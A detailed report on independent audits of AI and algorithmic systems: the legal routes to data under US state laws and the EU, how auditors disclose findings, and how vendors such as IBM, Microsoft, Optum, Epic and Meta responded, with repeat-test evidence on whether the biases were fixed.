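In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten measures on advanced AI in seven US states. Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. They require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and some require audits. None makes researchers liable or contains a safe harbor for good-faith security research carried out with an AI model.

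*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The developer arranges the audit, so academics can conduct it only if the developer chooses them. These laws also concern catastrophic risks, and New York's applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't cover a small hiring vendor whose tool rejects too many Black applicants.

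Disclose.io suggests that the laws could make some research harder. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, and most of the measures don't take into account whether the user had permission. The project presents this as an inference and notes that companies were already refusing such requests. Connecticut's law partly avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorization, but a developer there can still treat an authorized test as misuse.

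### European rights to data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers what US law does not, a right to data that a regulator can enforce. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has formally designated them. It offers two routes:

| | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Academics and researchers at non-profit organisations | Researchers at universities and other research organisations |
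| What they can get | Information that anyone can see on the service, in bulk | Data that only the platform holds, for example on its recommendation systems |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland |

Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need it. Those who receive internal data must also publish their results free of charge. Applicants don't have to live in the EU, but the research must concern "systemic risks" there, a category that includes discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative.

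The internal route opened only on October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, almost two years after the rest of the DSA fully applied. Enforcement has so far centred on public data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with incomplete or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping public data. X had tried to enforce its ban on scraping against researchers in California in the CCDH case. It challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

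### Chatbots, hiring tools and the AI Act

Article 40 covers a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as part of a designated service. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation, but the duty to give researchers data begins only after designation. Researchers can more easily get data about a chatbot inside a platform that the Commission has already designated. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the DSA into how X had built the chatbot Grok into its service. A model that businesses use through an API is generally neither an online platform nor a search engine, however many people it affects.

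The European rules that let researchers request data from designated platforms don't cover most hiring tools, because vendors like pymetrics sell software to employers and don't run a platform for the public. LinkedIn and Facebook are designated platforms, so European researchers could request data on who sees job adverts on them, which auditors in the United States could only estimate.

The EU's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk and requires its makers to test it, document it and arrange human oversight. Those rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed December 2, 2027 as the new date for uses such as hiring. Even then, the Act will give public authorities, but not academics, access to documents, training data and sometimes source code.

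European applicants have a right under data protection law to obtain the personal data that a company holds about them. An auditor could recruit volunteers to request their own scores and pool the answers, though volunteers may differ from other applicants and each would have to make a separate request. Only a very large campaign could match the four million applications that pymetrics handed over voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues, who had to negotiate for those records, recommend that policymakers create "new pathways for independent research" into hiring algorithms.

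## How findings are disclosed and how vendors respond

An auditor with a finding has to decide whether to tell the vendor or the public first. Security researchers usually report a flaw to the vendor privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish it even if the vendor hasn't fixed it. The delay protects users, because attackers can exploit a security hole as soon as they read about it.

The finding that a product misclassifies darker-skinned women can't be used to break into a system, so auditors of error rates have less reason to delay publication than researchers who find security flaws. Notifying the vendor privately first still lets it point out mistakes in the test and start on a fix, but it also gives the vendor time to prepare a rebuttal while customers keep using the product without warning.

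### The Gender Shades timetable

Buolamwini and Gebru modelled their disclosure of the Gender Shades results on the way security researchers report vulnerabilities. They sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the maker of Face++, with the companies' names removed, and told them when it would become public.

| Date | Event | Days after the private notice |
|---|---|---|
| December 19, 2017 | The companies receive the paper without names | 0 |
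| February 9, 2018 | *The New York Times* covers the study and links to the paper, which names the companies | 52 |
| February 23, 2018 | IBM releases a new version | 66 |
| February 24, 2018 | Buolamwini and Gebru's paper goes before an academic conference | 67 |
| June 26, 2018 | Microsoft releases a new version | 189 |
| June 27, 2018 | Megvii releases a new version | 190 |

The public release included IBM's reply, and Buolamwini presented the company's results for its updated software next to her own, with a link to IBM's. Publishing a reply with the finding is fair to the vendor and tells customers what the company says it has done. But readers may take the vendor's figure as confirmed. In this case, outside testers later measured an error rate about five times as high as the one IBM reported.

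IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had not released new versions when Gender Shades named them. IBM released one two weeks later, and Microsoft and Megvii released theirs within a day of each other in June. This timing suggests that publicity and rivalry mattered more than the private notice, although retraining takes time and Microsoft and Megvii may have started in December. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is unusually direct evidence that an audit played a part. Megvii said less than either company, at least in English.

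### Standard flaw reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found no channel for reporting problems at 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The policies that cover AI mostly concern security. 90% of them covered copying a model through its answers, 45% covered harmful output, and 17% covered invented facts. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with public records of AI failures, most of which involved harmful content. An academic with evidence that a system makes more errors for some racial groups may therefore be unable to report it through the vendor's form.

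In 2025 researchers at Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions proposed a common system for reporting AI flaws, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarises. It has three parts: a standard report form with rules of good conduct, the legal protection for researchers that some of the same people had proposed in 2024, and a "Disclosure Coordination Center". Because models with similar training data or designs often share flaws, the center would pass each report to every affected developer. It would also keep a public record of flaws and developers' responses.

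Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a form for reporting AI failures, described in *FLARE-AI*, after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. The existing systems collect very different information. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while one run by MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. Three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. Most record which model failed, but not which version or whether the person reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. Developers said they needed those details to fix the problem.

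FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw, including one that has not yet harmed anyone. Reporters first state whether harm has occurred, whether somebody could exploit the flaw deliberately, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence. Their answers determine the later questions. Six fields are required, and a full report has up to 30. The software then produces a machine-readable file and can send it to the developers, security agencies and incident databases that the reporter selects.

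Suppose an auditor finds that four speech recognition services make more errors for speakers with a certain accent. Under the older systems, the auditor fills in four forms, and a fifth vendor with the same fault hears nothing. With FLARE-AI, the auditor writes one report and can add the fifth vendor to the list. Each vendor still decides whether to act.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in developing FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations consulted have promised to connect their own systems to it. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster responses, which they leave to future work. FLARE-AI keeps no central record of reports, which protects reporters and avoids creating a target for attackers. But it therefore lacks the part of the 2025 proposal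 that would have let the public check whether a developer had fixed anything.

### Features withdrawn

Twitter, HireVue and Microsoft each withdrew a feature that outsiders had criticised. Each company faced pressure from something besides an academic audit.

Twitter's software chose which part of a large photograph to show in the feed. In September 2020 users posted long images with a Black face at one end and a white face at the other, and many found that the preview showed the white face. Twitter replied that its tests before release had found no racial or gender bias, and promised further analysis. In May 2021 it published results showing that the software's choices differed from an even split by 4 percentage points in favour of white people over Black people, and by 8 in favour of women over men. By then, Twitter had begun showing ordinary photographs in full in its phone apps.

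The first testers were mostly ordinary users, not academics, and the pressure on Twitter came from publicity. The fix was also easy, since Twitter could stop cropping photos without building a fairer way to crop them. The company went further than most by releasing the code and offering prizes for finding other biases in it. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won in August 2021 by showing that the software favored faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

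HireVue announced in January 2021, when it publicised ORCAA's audit, that it had stopped scoring job applicants on their facial movements in video interviews. It continued to score what they said. By the time of the announcement, the complaint to the Federal Trade Commission was more than a year old, and Illinois had begun regulating AI analysis of video interviews. HireVue's chief executive said that the feature's value to customers no longer justified the concern.

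Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its face analysis service would stop guessing people's emotions, gender and age. New customers lost these labels at once, and existing customers had a year to adapt. Gender Shades had already tested the gender labels, and Lauren Rhue's 2018 study *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* had found that Microsoft's product read more negative emotions in portraits of Black basketball players than in those of white players.

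Microsoft said it ended the emotion labels because scientists disagreed about what emotions are and whether faces reveal them reliably, and because the labels raised privacy concerns. The European Commission had also proposed rules on emotion recognition the year before. Microsoft had improved its gender classifier in 2018, so the error gap that Gender Shades reported cannot fully explain a withdrawal four years later.

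### Limits on police sales

In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on face recognition within four days of one another. IBM said on June 8 that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to US police departments and would not do so until a national law governed its use.

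The timing suggests a cause other than the audits. A police officer had murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis on May 25, and protests against police racism had spread across the country. Gender Shades had come out more than two years earlier, and Amazon had spent much of the time since then disputing its critics' methods.

The audits probably still influenced what the companies did once the protests began. Amazon shareholders had cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had restricted public bodies' use of the technology. Campaigners therefore had a specific demand and published evidence for it when the companies came under pressure. Nobody can say what the companies would have done if only the audits or only the protests had happened.

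Limiting sales does not fix the software's errors, and what the limit covers depends on how the company words it. The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that in 2023 IBM won a contract to supply the British government with a system for matching faces and fingerprints. IBM said this was not the general-purpose technology it had stopped selling.

### A joint repair in health care

A vendor that wants to keep selling a product can work with its critics. The best-documented example began when Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as more time with nurses (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). News reports identified the vendor as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

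The researchers had the risk scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to be put forward automatically for the programme. At the threshold score, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The software's designers had trained it to predict medical costs as a substitute for medical need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. Accurate cost predictions therefore gave them lower scores than their health justified.

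Obermeyer and colleagues approached the company before publication. The company repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. The two sides then built a version that predicted a mixture of health and costs, and the excess fell to 7,758:

(48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 ≈ 84%

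New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group when the study came out in October 2019, demanding that it stop using the software or show that it was not discriminatory. The joint work had started earlier, so the letter can't have prompted it. Cooperation was easy because the fault lay in one design choice that the company could change without collecting new data, and because the researchers did not name the company in the paper and offered their help for free.

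The 84% reduction comes from an experimental version that the company tested on past records. It does not show how many hospitals later received a corrected product, or whether their Black patients got more care.

### A revision after a public dispute

Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software to many US hospitals, has a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and Epic at first defended its product.

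Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, at a threshold within Epic's recommended range. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843, or 12%, involved sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their hospital, as it expected customers to do. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company had changed the definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

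The changes addressed what the Michigan researchers had criticised, but STAT had also been investigating the model for more than a year. In September 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration published guidance indicating that it would regulate such software as a medical device. Epic also had commercial reasons to revise the product, since hospitals were complaining of too many alerts. The new advice also moved some of the work of making the model accurate from Epic to its customers.

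### Harver's silence

Harver, the owner of pymetrics, had not commented on the adverse impact findings when Lichtenberg reported them on May 26, 2026. HR Dive's report quotes two of the researchers but nobody from the company. Harver may have fixed the problem, since the data agreement allowed immediate repairs, but outsiders have no evidence of a fix without a statement or newer records.

The vendor may also face less legal risk than its customers. Bana, one of the researchers, says that legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor" (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). That could change, because the judge in a lawsuit against Workday, another supplier of hiring software, has ruled that the vendor can count as an employer under federal discrimination law.

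Employers can act without waiting for Harver. Bana told HR Dive that employers could let a random sample of applicants past the first stage, whatever the tool recommends, and see how those applicants do. An employer would then learn whether the tool was rejecting people who would have done well.

### A police force that stopped using the software

One customer that responded to a test was Essex Police, in the east of England. The force used live facial recognition software from Corsight, an Israeli company, to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test it. Corsight neither employed the researchers nor controlled the test, but the force had an interest in the result.

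Wilding and Booth describe the test in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The researchers had 188 actors walk past police cameras in Chelmsford, and the system recognised about half of those on the watchlist. It was better at recognising men than women, and significantly better at recognising Black participants than others.

The disparity in Chelmsford ran in the opposite direction from the one in Gender Shades. The problem was greater accuracy for Black people on the watchlist, who were more likely to be caught than white people on it.

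Mistaken matches were rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the participants. If each mistake were equally likely to affect any participant, four or more of the six would be Black about one time in 27. Three or more would be Black about one time in six, so whether the result looks suspicious depends on a single match. A separate test by the National Physical Laboratory, a government institute, also found the highest rate of correct matches for Black men and the lowest for white men, but the difference was not statistically significant.

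The pause became public in March 2026 but probably began in 2025. The Cambridge team tested the system between December 2024 and March 2025, and Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the force last used it on August 26, 2025. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), disclosed the pause around the time of its *Essex Police* (2026) audit, dated March 17. The force had stopped before the audit began, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), so the regulator was not the immediate cause. But British police have a legal duty to consider equality, which gave Essex a reason to act that most private customers lack.

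The force told Wilding and Booth that it had worked with the software provider on the results and an update, sought further academic advice and revised its procedures. It said it was now confident it could start again. *BBC* (2026), a summary of a BBC report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, said on March 20 that the force was set to resume after a software update.

It is less clear what the update fixed. The force's own review, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), states that the match threshold had stayed at 55 out of 100 in every deployment, and that Cambridge had judged performance at that setting to be equitable after the laboratory's tests. But the Cambridge report published the following month said its findings raised "questions about fairness that require continued monitoring". The force's statement gave no error rates for the updated software.

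### What companies tell investors

Individual cases can't show how companies usually respond. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined many companies at once through the reports they file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a company can be held liable for misleading statements in them.

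The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. For 1,901 of them, a company that supplied or used the system had filed reports both before and after the incident. A language model sorted the incidents and the passages in the reports into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or privacy violations, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of both. The researchers then checked whether each incident's type of risk appeared in the company's last report before the incident and its first report afterward.

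| Where the type of risk appeared | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Only 23 incidents, about 1%, led a company to revise its description of a risk to refer to the product, technology or harm involved. Companies reported 33 incidents themselves. When the filings already covered the type of risk, companies usually left the passage unchanged or made changes unrelated to the incident.

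Companies have since begun to disclose far more AI risks. The share of incidents whose type appeared in neither filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies' own failures seem to have prompted little of this disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a type of AI risk, and only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at that company. Most came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when many companies added AI warnings at about the same time.

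The incident databases list some audits as incidents, including the 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues of five speech recognition services. None of the five vendors mentioned unequal performance between groups in its last filing before the study or its first one after. Microsoft had warned that datasets might "contain biased information", which a looser standard might have counted as a mention. The comparison covered only those two filings for each company, so the vendors may have disclosed the risk later.

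These figures measure disclosure to investors, not whether vendors fixed their systems. A vendor can retrain a speech recognition service without telling investors, or warn them about bias every year without fixing anything. Microsoft's filings already included a general warning about biased data when Rhue published the basketball study, and the company left the warning unchanged in its next report. It sold the emotion labels for another three and a half years.

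Some of the incidents led to product changes. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press rather than the filings.

### Why famous cases overstate success

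People mostly hear about an audit when something happens afterwards, which can make audits seem more likely to lead to fixes than they are. Suppose researchers publish 200 audits and 20 of them lead to a fix. Journalists cover 15 of those 20, because a company changing its product is news, but only 30 of the other 180. Someone who knows only the covered audits would see fixes in 15 of 45, or 33%, when the true rate is 10%.

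Cases in which vendors leave a reported flaw unfixed are documented less often than fixes, because most auditors have no reason to write a second paper reporting that a company ignored the first. Piao and colleagues mention one known case, in which researchers told several vendors that hidden characters in a text could disrupt their language software. The researchers received little response, and most of the vendors did not fix the flaw at the time.

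Incident databases have the same weakness because they rely on news coverage, and they overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries. The securities study also leaves out companies such as OpenAI that don't file with the US regulator. A small hiring vendor whose customers are other businesses has less public reputation to lose than Microsoft or Twitter, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how it would respond.

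The best-known changes vendors made in response to audits were often easy to make. Twitter could show photographs uncropped, HireVue dropped a feature that its chief executive thought was no longer worth the trouble, and Optum's software needed a different target for its predictions. Auditors will probably meet more resistance when the fault is in a vendor's main product and has no simple remedy.

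Birhane and colleagues concluded that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. They advise auditors to name the product and ask for a specific change. That advice fits Gender Shades and the campaigns against police face recognition, but it is based on a pattern among published audits rather than an experiment. Auditors may choose to name and campaign against companies they already expect to give way.

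To estimate fairly how often audits lead to fixes, researchers would need to start with a list of audits compiled without knowledge of the outcomes and follow every vendor on it for a fixed period. The 341 academic studies that Birhane and colleagues gathered could supply such a list. The estimate would include vendors that made no announcement, and repeat tests could show whether they had changed their products.

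## What repeat tests show about fixes

Customers can't tell from a vendor's announcement whether an update has reduced a fault, so someone has to rerun the original test on the new version. The best-documented repeat test is that of Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph.

### Gender Shades, fifteen months later

The original measurements dated from April and May 2017. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that on August 21, 2018, the researchers sent the same portraits of members of parliament to the current versions of all three products and applied the same counting rule. They had not shared the photographs with the public or any company between the two tests.

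They also tested two products that the first audit had left out. They chose Amazon's Rekognition because police were using it, and a product from Kairos, a small face recognition company, because its chief executive had responded publicly to Gender Shades.

| | New version, days after private notice | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Error gap, 2017 (points) | Error gap, 2018 (points) | Change in gap (points) |
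|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.7 | −17.7 |
| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 | −19.3 |
| Face++ | 190 | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 | −30.1 |
| Amazon | – | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.4 | unknown |
| Kairos | – | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 | unknown |

These drops are too large to be due to chance. IBM's true error rate on similar portraits of darker-skinned women was probably between 13% and 22% in 2018, well below the 2017 range of 29% to 41%.

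The gaps narrowed without any of the three products becoming less accurate on lighter-skinned men, the group with the fewest errors in 2018. Error rates fell by 9.7 to 18.7 percentage points for women and by 0.2 to 5.2 points for men. The overall error rate fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the vendors did not have to give up overall accuracy to narrow the gaps.

Despite the improvement, all three products still made most of their errors on darker-skinned women, and IBM's misclassified about one in six of these women.

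### Whether the audit caused the improvement

Amazon and Kairos can't serve as the comparison group that a causal claim needs, because nobody measured their products in 2017. The first audit had not named them, and their gaps in August 2018 resembled those of the named products before that audit, but the 2018 figures don't show how much the gaps had changed since 2017. If Amazon's gap was 50 points in 2017, it narrowed by almost 19 points without an audit, about as much as IBM's and Microsoft's did. If it was 32 points, it hardly changed.

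Kairos is also a poor control because it knew about Gender Shades and had responded to it. The repeat study acknowledges that it can't determine how fast the unnamed products were improving. But it concludes that the audit was much more effective at reducing disparities in the named products than in the others, which requires comparing how fast the two groups improved.

Face software was also improving without audits. In NIST's long-running tests of face recognition, errors have roughly halved every two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Over the 15 months between the two audits, that pace would cut an error rate by about 35%:

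1 − 0.5^(15/24) ≈ 0.35

The error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 51% at IBM, 88% at Face++ and 93% at Microsoft. Ordinary progress could account for a good part of IBM's improvement but much less of the other two companies'. This estimate is rough because it is based on progress in face recognition, and gender classification is a different task that may have been improving faster.

The vendors could also have tuned their products to portraits like those in the benchmark, which the published paper described in detail. Testing the new versions on a second balanced set would have helped to show whether they had, but the researchers left that to future work.

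The timing of the releases and the vendors' own statements weigh against these doubts. All three vendors released new versions within about six months of receiving the paper, and IBM and Microsoft cited Gender Shades when they announced theirs. Both companies specifically described improvements for combinations of gender and skin type, the audit's distinctive finding, which makes it less likely that they were presenting routine updates as a response to criticism. The repeat test confirmed those improvements.

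The distribution of the gains is weaker evidence than it first appears. Darker-skinned women gained the most percentage points at all three companies, which is what we'd expect if engineers had worked on the reported fault. They also had by far the most room for improvement, because a group with an error rate of 0.3% can't gain 17 points. Proportional changes give a different picture:

| Fall in error rate, 2017 to 2018 | Darker-skinned women | Everyone |
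|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93% | 92% |
| Face++ | 88% | 84% |
| IBM | 51% | 64% |

At Microsoft and Face++, errors fell by nearly the same proportion for darker-skinned women, the audit's main focus, as for the whole benchmark. IBM's update reduced errors by a smaller proportion for darker-skinned women than for the other groups.

Gender Shades probably prompted the updates at IBM and Microsoft, or at least brought them forward, but how much of the improvement is due to the audit is unknown. The evidence that the audit had an effect is weakest for Megvii, the maker of Face++, even though its product improved the most, because the company said little about the audit in English and the researchers did not search Chinese media.

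### What the fix left out

IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all emphasised better training data as the remedy, though outsiders never learned exactly what they had changed. To address the faults that Gender Shades had found, IBM built a dataset, Diversity in Faces, from photographs that people had posted on Flickr under Creative Commons licences, but those people had not agreed to let a company use their faces to develop face recognition.

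The repeat test also covered only gender classification. In December 2019, NIST published results for a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It tested 189 algorithms from most of the industry on 18.27 million images of about 8.49 million people.

In this task, a false positive matches two different people, and a false negative fails to match two photographs of one person. NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. False positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans, although some algorithms developed in China reversed this pattern. Among Americans, false positives in this task were most common for American Indians. In separate tests, where the software searched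 a collection of photographs for a match, they were most common for African American women.

NIST was not testing gender classification, so these results don't mean that the 2018 fixes failed. They show that a vendor's success on one task is no evidence about its performance on another. The most equitable algorithms in the NIST test were also among the most accurate, which suggests that good performance did not require large gaps between groups.

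### NIST's more recent figures

Large differences remain in much more accurate software. The Federation of American Scientists analysed NIST results from March 2025, in which the software compared high-quality portraits of different people:

| Groups compared | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|
| West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, most accurate algorithm | 358 |
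| West Africans and Eastern Europeans, average of the top ten algorithms | about 23 |
| Women and men, average of the top ten | 4.6 |
| People over 65 and people aged 20 to 35, average of the top ten | 2.9 |

The figure of 358 compares the highest and lowest values in a large table, and such ratios are unreliable when the groups are small. Photographs from different countries may differ in camera and lighting, and some may be labelled with the wrong name, which causes a correct match to be counted as a false positive. The chief scientist of a leading vendor said that the difference between racial groups in practice was closer to a factor of 1.5. The vendor has an interest in the answer, but NIST's portraits don't represent every use of the software either.

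NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that differences in false positives between demographic groups occur even with good images, and that they can arise when a group is under-represented in the training data. A vendor therefore can't remove them just by having customers use better cameras.

More recent NIST results support the same conclusion. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother, who runs the tests, showed results for an algorithm from the vendor Innovatrics. At one fixed threshold, it wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from Poland and about one in 1,550 pairs from Ghana, a rate about 15 times as high.

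Results vary even more when algorithms search a large collection for a match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives three examples. Compared with its rate for Eastern European women, one algorithm raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women, and another did so about 19 times as often for West African women. For the third, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

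Part of this variation comes from the collection that the software searched. It contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances for a false match. If most false matches occur within a group, adjusting roughly for group size lowers the ratio of 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio of 19 to about 50. NIST warns that the raw figures do not apply to other collections.

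### Better accuracy with the same inequality

Whether these gaps are shrinking depends on how they are measured. Suppose a system wrongly matches 40 per million pairs of men and 160 per million pairs of women, and a new version halves both rates. The gap falls from 120 to 60 per million, but women are still four times as likely as men to be falsely matched.

A gap in percentage points is a better measure of how many extra errors a group will experience. A ratio may be a better warning for harder conditions, such as security footage, where all the error rates are higher. But a ratio can fail to show improvement. Microsoft's product made no errors on lighter-skinned men in 2017 or 2018, so its ratio would have been infinite both before and after a large improvement.

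NIST has run an unusually long series of repeat tests, testing successive versions of products under the same conditions. The Federation of American Scientists examined eight companies that had submitted at least four versions and had a product among the 20 most accurate. It tracked three ratios: West Africans to Eastern Europeans, women to men, and older to younger people. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced all three over time. SenseTime's increased, and the other four companies had mixed results.

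The same chief scientist credited NIST's tests with helping the company find and reduce racial differences. But SenseTime's ratios grew even though NIST published comparable figures for it, so publicity alone was evidently not enough. Participation is also voluntary, and the series has no data on vendors that don't take part.

### Meta's advert delivery

Meta changed its advert system under legal pressure, after journalists, civil rights groups and academics had reported discrimination in how it delivered adverts. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, the company agreed to make the audience that sees a housing advert more like the audience eligible to see it. It then voluntarily extended the new software, called the Variance Reduction System, to job and credit adverts.

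The settlement defines an advert's variance as half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the actual one, counted in views:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

If men and women should each receive half of an advert's views but men receive 40% and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%. When an advert's variance grows too large, Meta's software raises or lowers its bids, made on the advertiser's behalf, to show the advert to particular users.

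Meta proposes and pays the firm that checks compliance, subject to the department's consent. The firm runs no adverts of its own and recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first fully independent test.

The researchers ran each advert twice, once with the system and once without. They switched it on by labelling the advert as housing, even though it was for something else, such as a hair product, golf or a university course. Six adverts, two characteristics (race and gender) and three audiences gave 36 pairs. Each advert ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. They built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

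The old and new forms of delivery ran side by side, so general improvements to Meta's software could not explain the difference between them, as they might in the Gender Shades repeat. The two copies went to different audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other, but repeating each pair on three audiences reduced the influence of any one audience.

| | Without the system | With the system |
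|---|---|---|
| Race: pairs with variance below 10% | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Race: pairs with variance below 5% | not above 0 | 15 of 18 |
| Average number of people reached | baseline | 9.8% lower |
| Average cost of reaching 1,000 people | baseline | 12.0% higher |

Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without the system, so there was less to correct.

The measured success on race depends partly on an assumption about the eligible audience. Outsiders can't see that audience as Meta calculates it, so Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average audience of the adverts that used the system. Those adverts were therefore likely to fall close to the estimate. Very different adverts reached similar audiences once the system was on, which is evidence of an effect, but the results can't confirm that those audiences matched Meta's own target.

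Meta's system also meant that an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people, including among those the system was meant to help. In four of six tests of the hair product advert, both groups being compared saw it less, which the researchers call levelling down. They also tried splitting the advert's budget instead. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less, so fairer delivery did not require this loss of reach.

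The fix looked much weaker for employment, the category most relevant to the earlier audits of Facebook. When the researchers labelled the hair product advert as housing, about 43% to 44% of its views went to Black users. With an employment or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without the system. The variance stayed above 10%. The test used only one advert and three audiences, and it measured differences by race, whereas the 2021 audit of Facebook's job adverts had found differences by gender. The result is still good reason to doubt Meta's voluntary extension of the system until someone repeats the test with real job adverts.

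Even for housing, the settlement's measure counts views rather than people, so an advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no gender variance. Meta must keep racial variance below 10% for only 81% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views, so a company could in principle meet such a target while exempting the adverts that account for most views. Imana and colleagues have no evidence that Meta did this.

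A remedy agreed in a settlement may not remove the bias. In an earlier settlement, reached in 2019, Meta promised a fair housing group that it would change its tools for finding audiences similar to an advertiser's existing customers. A later outside audit, which Imana and colleagues cite, found that demographic bias persisted in the revised tools.

### Speech recognition since 2020

The 2020 audit found that five speech recognition services made far more errors for Black speakers. Gender Shades had a repeat test, but nobody appears to have published a new run of the 2020 audit's 4,282 snippets through the same five services.

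Later studies of other speakers can't substitute for repeating the original test. Scott and colleagues tested four services in 2022 and found an average gap of 5 points between Black and white speakers, compared with 16 in the 2020 audit. But the reading task used in 2022 was easier, which could explain the smaller gap even if the software hadn't changed.

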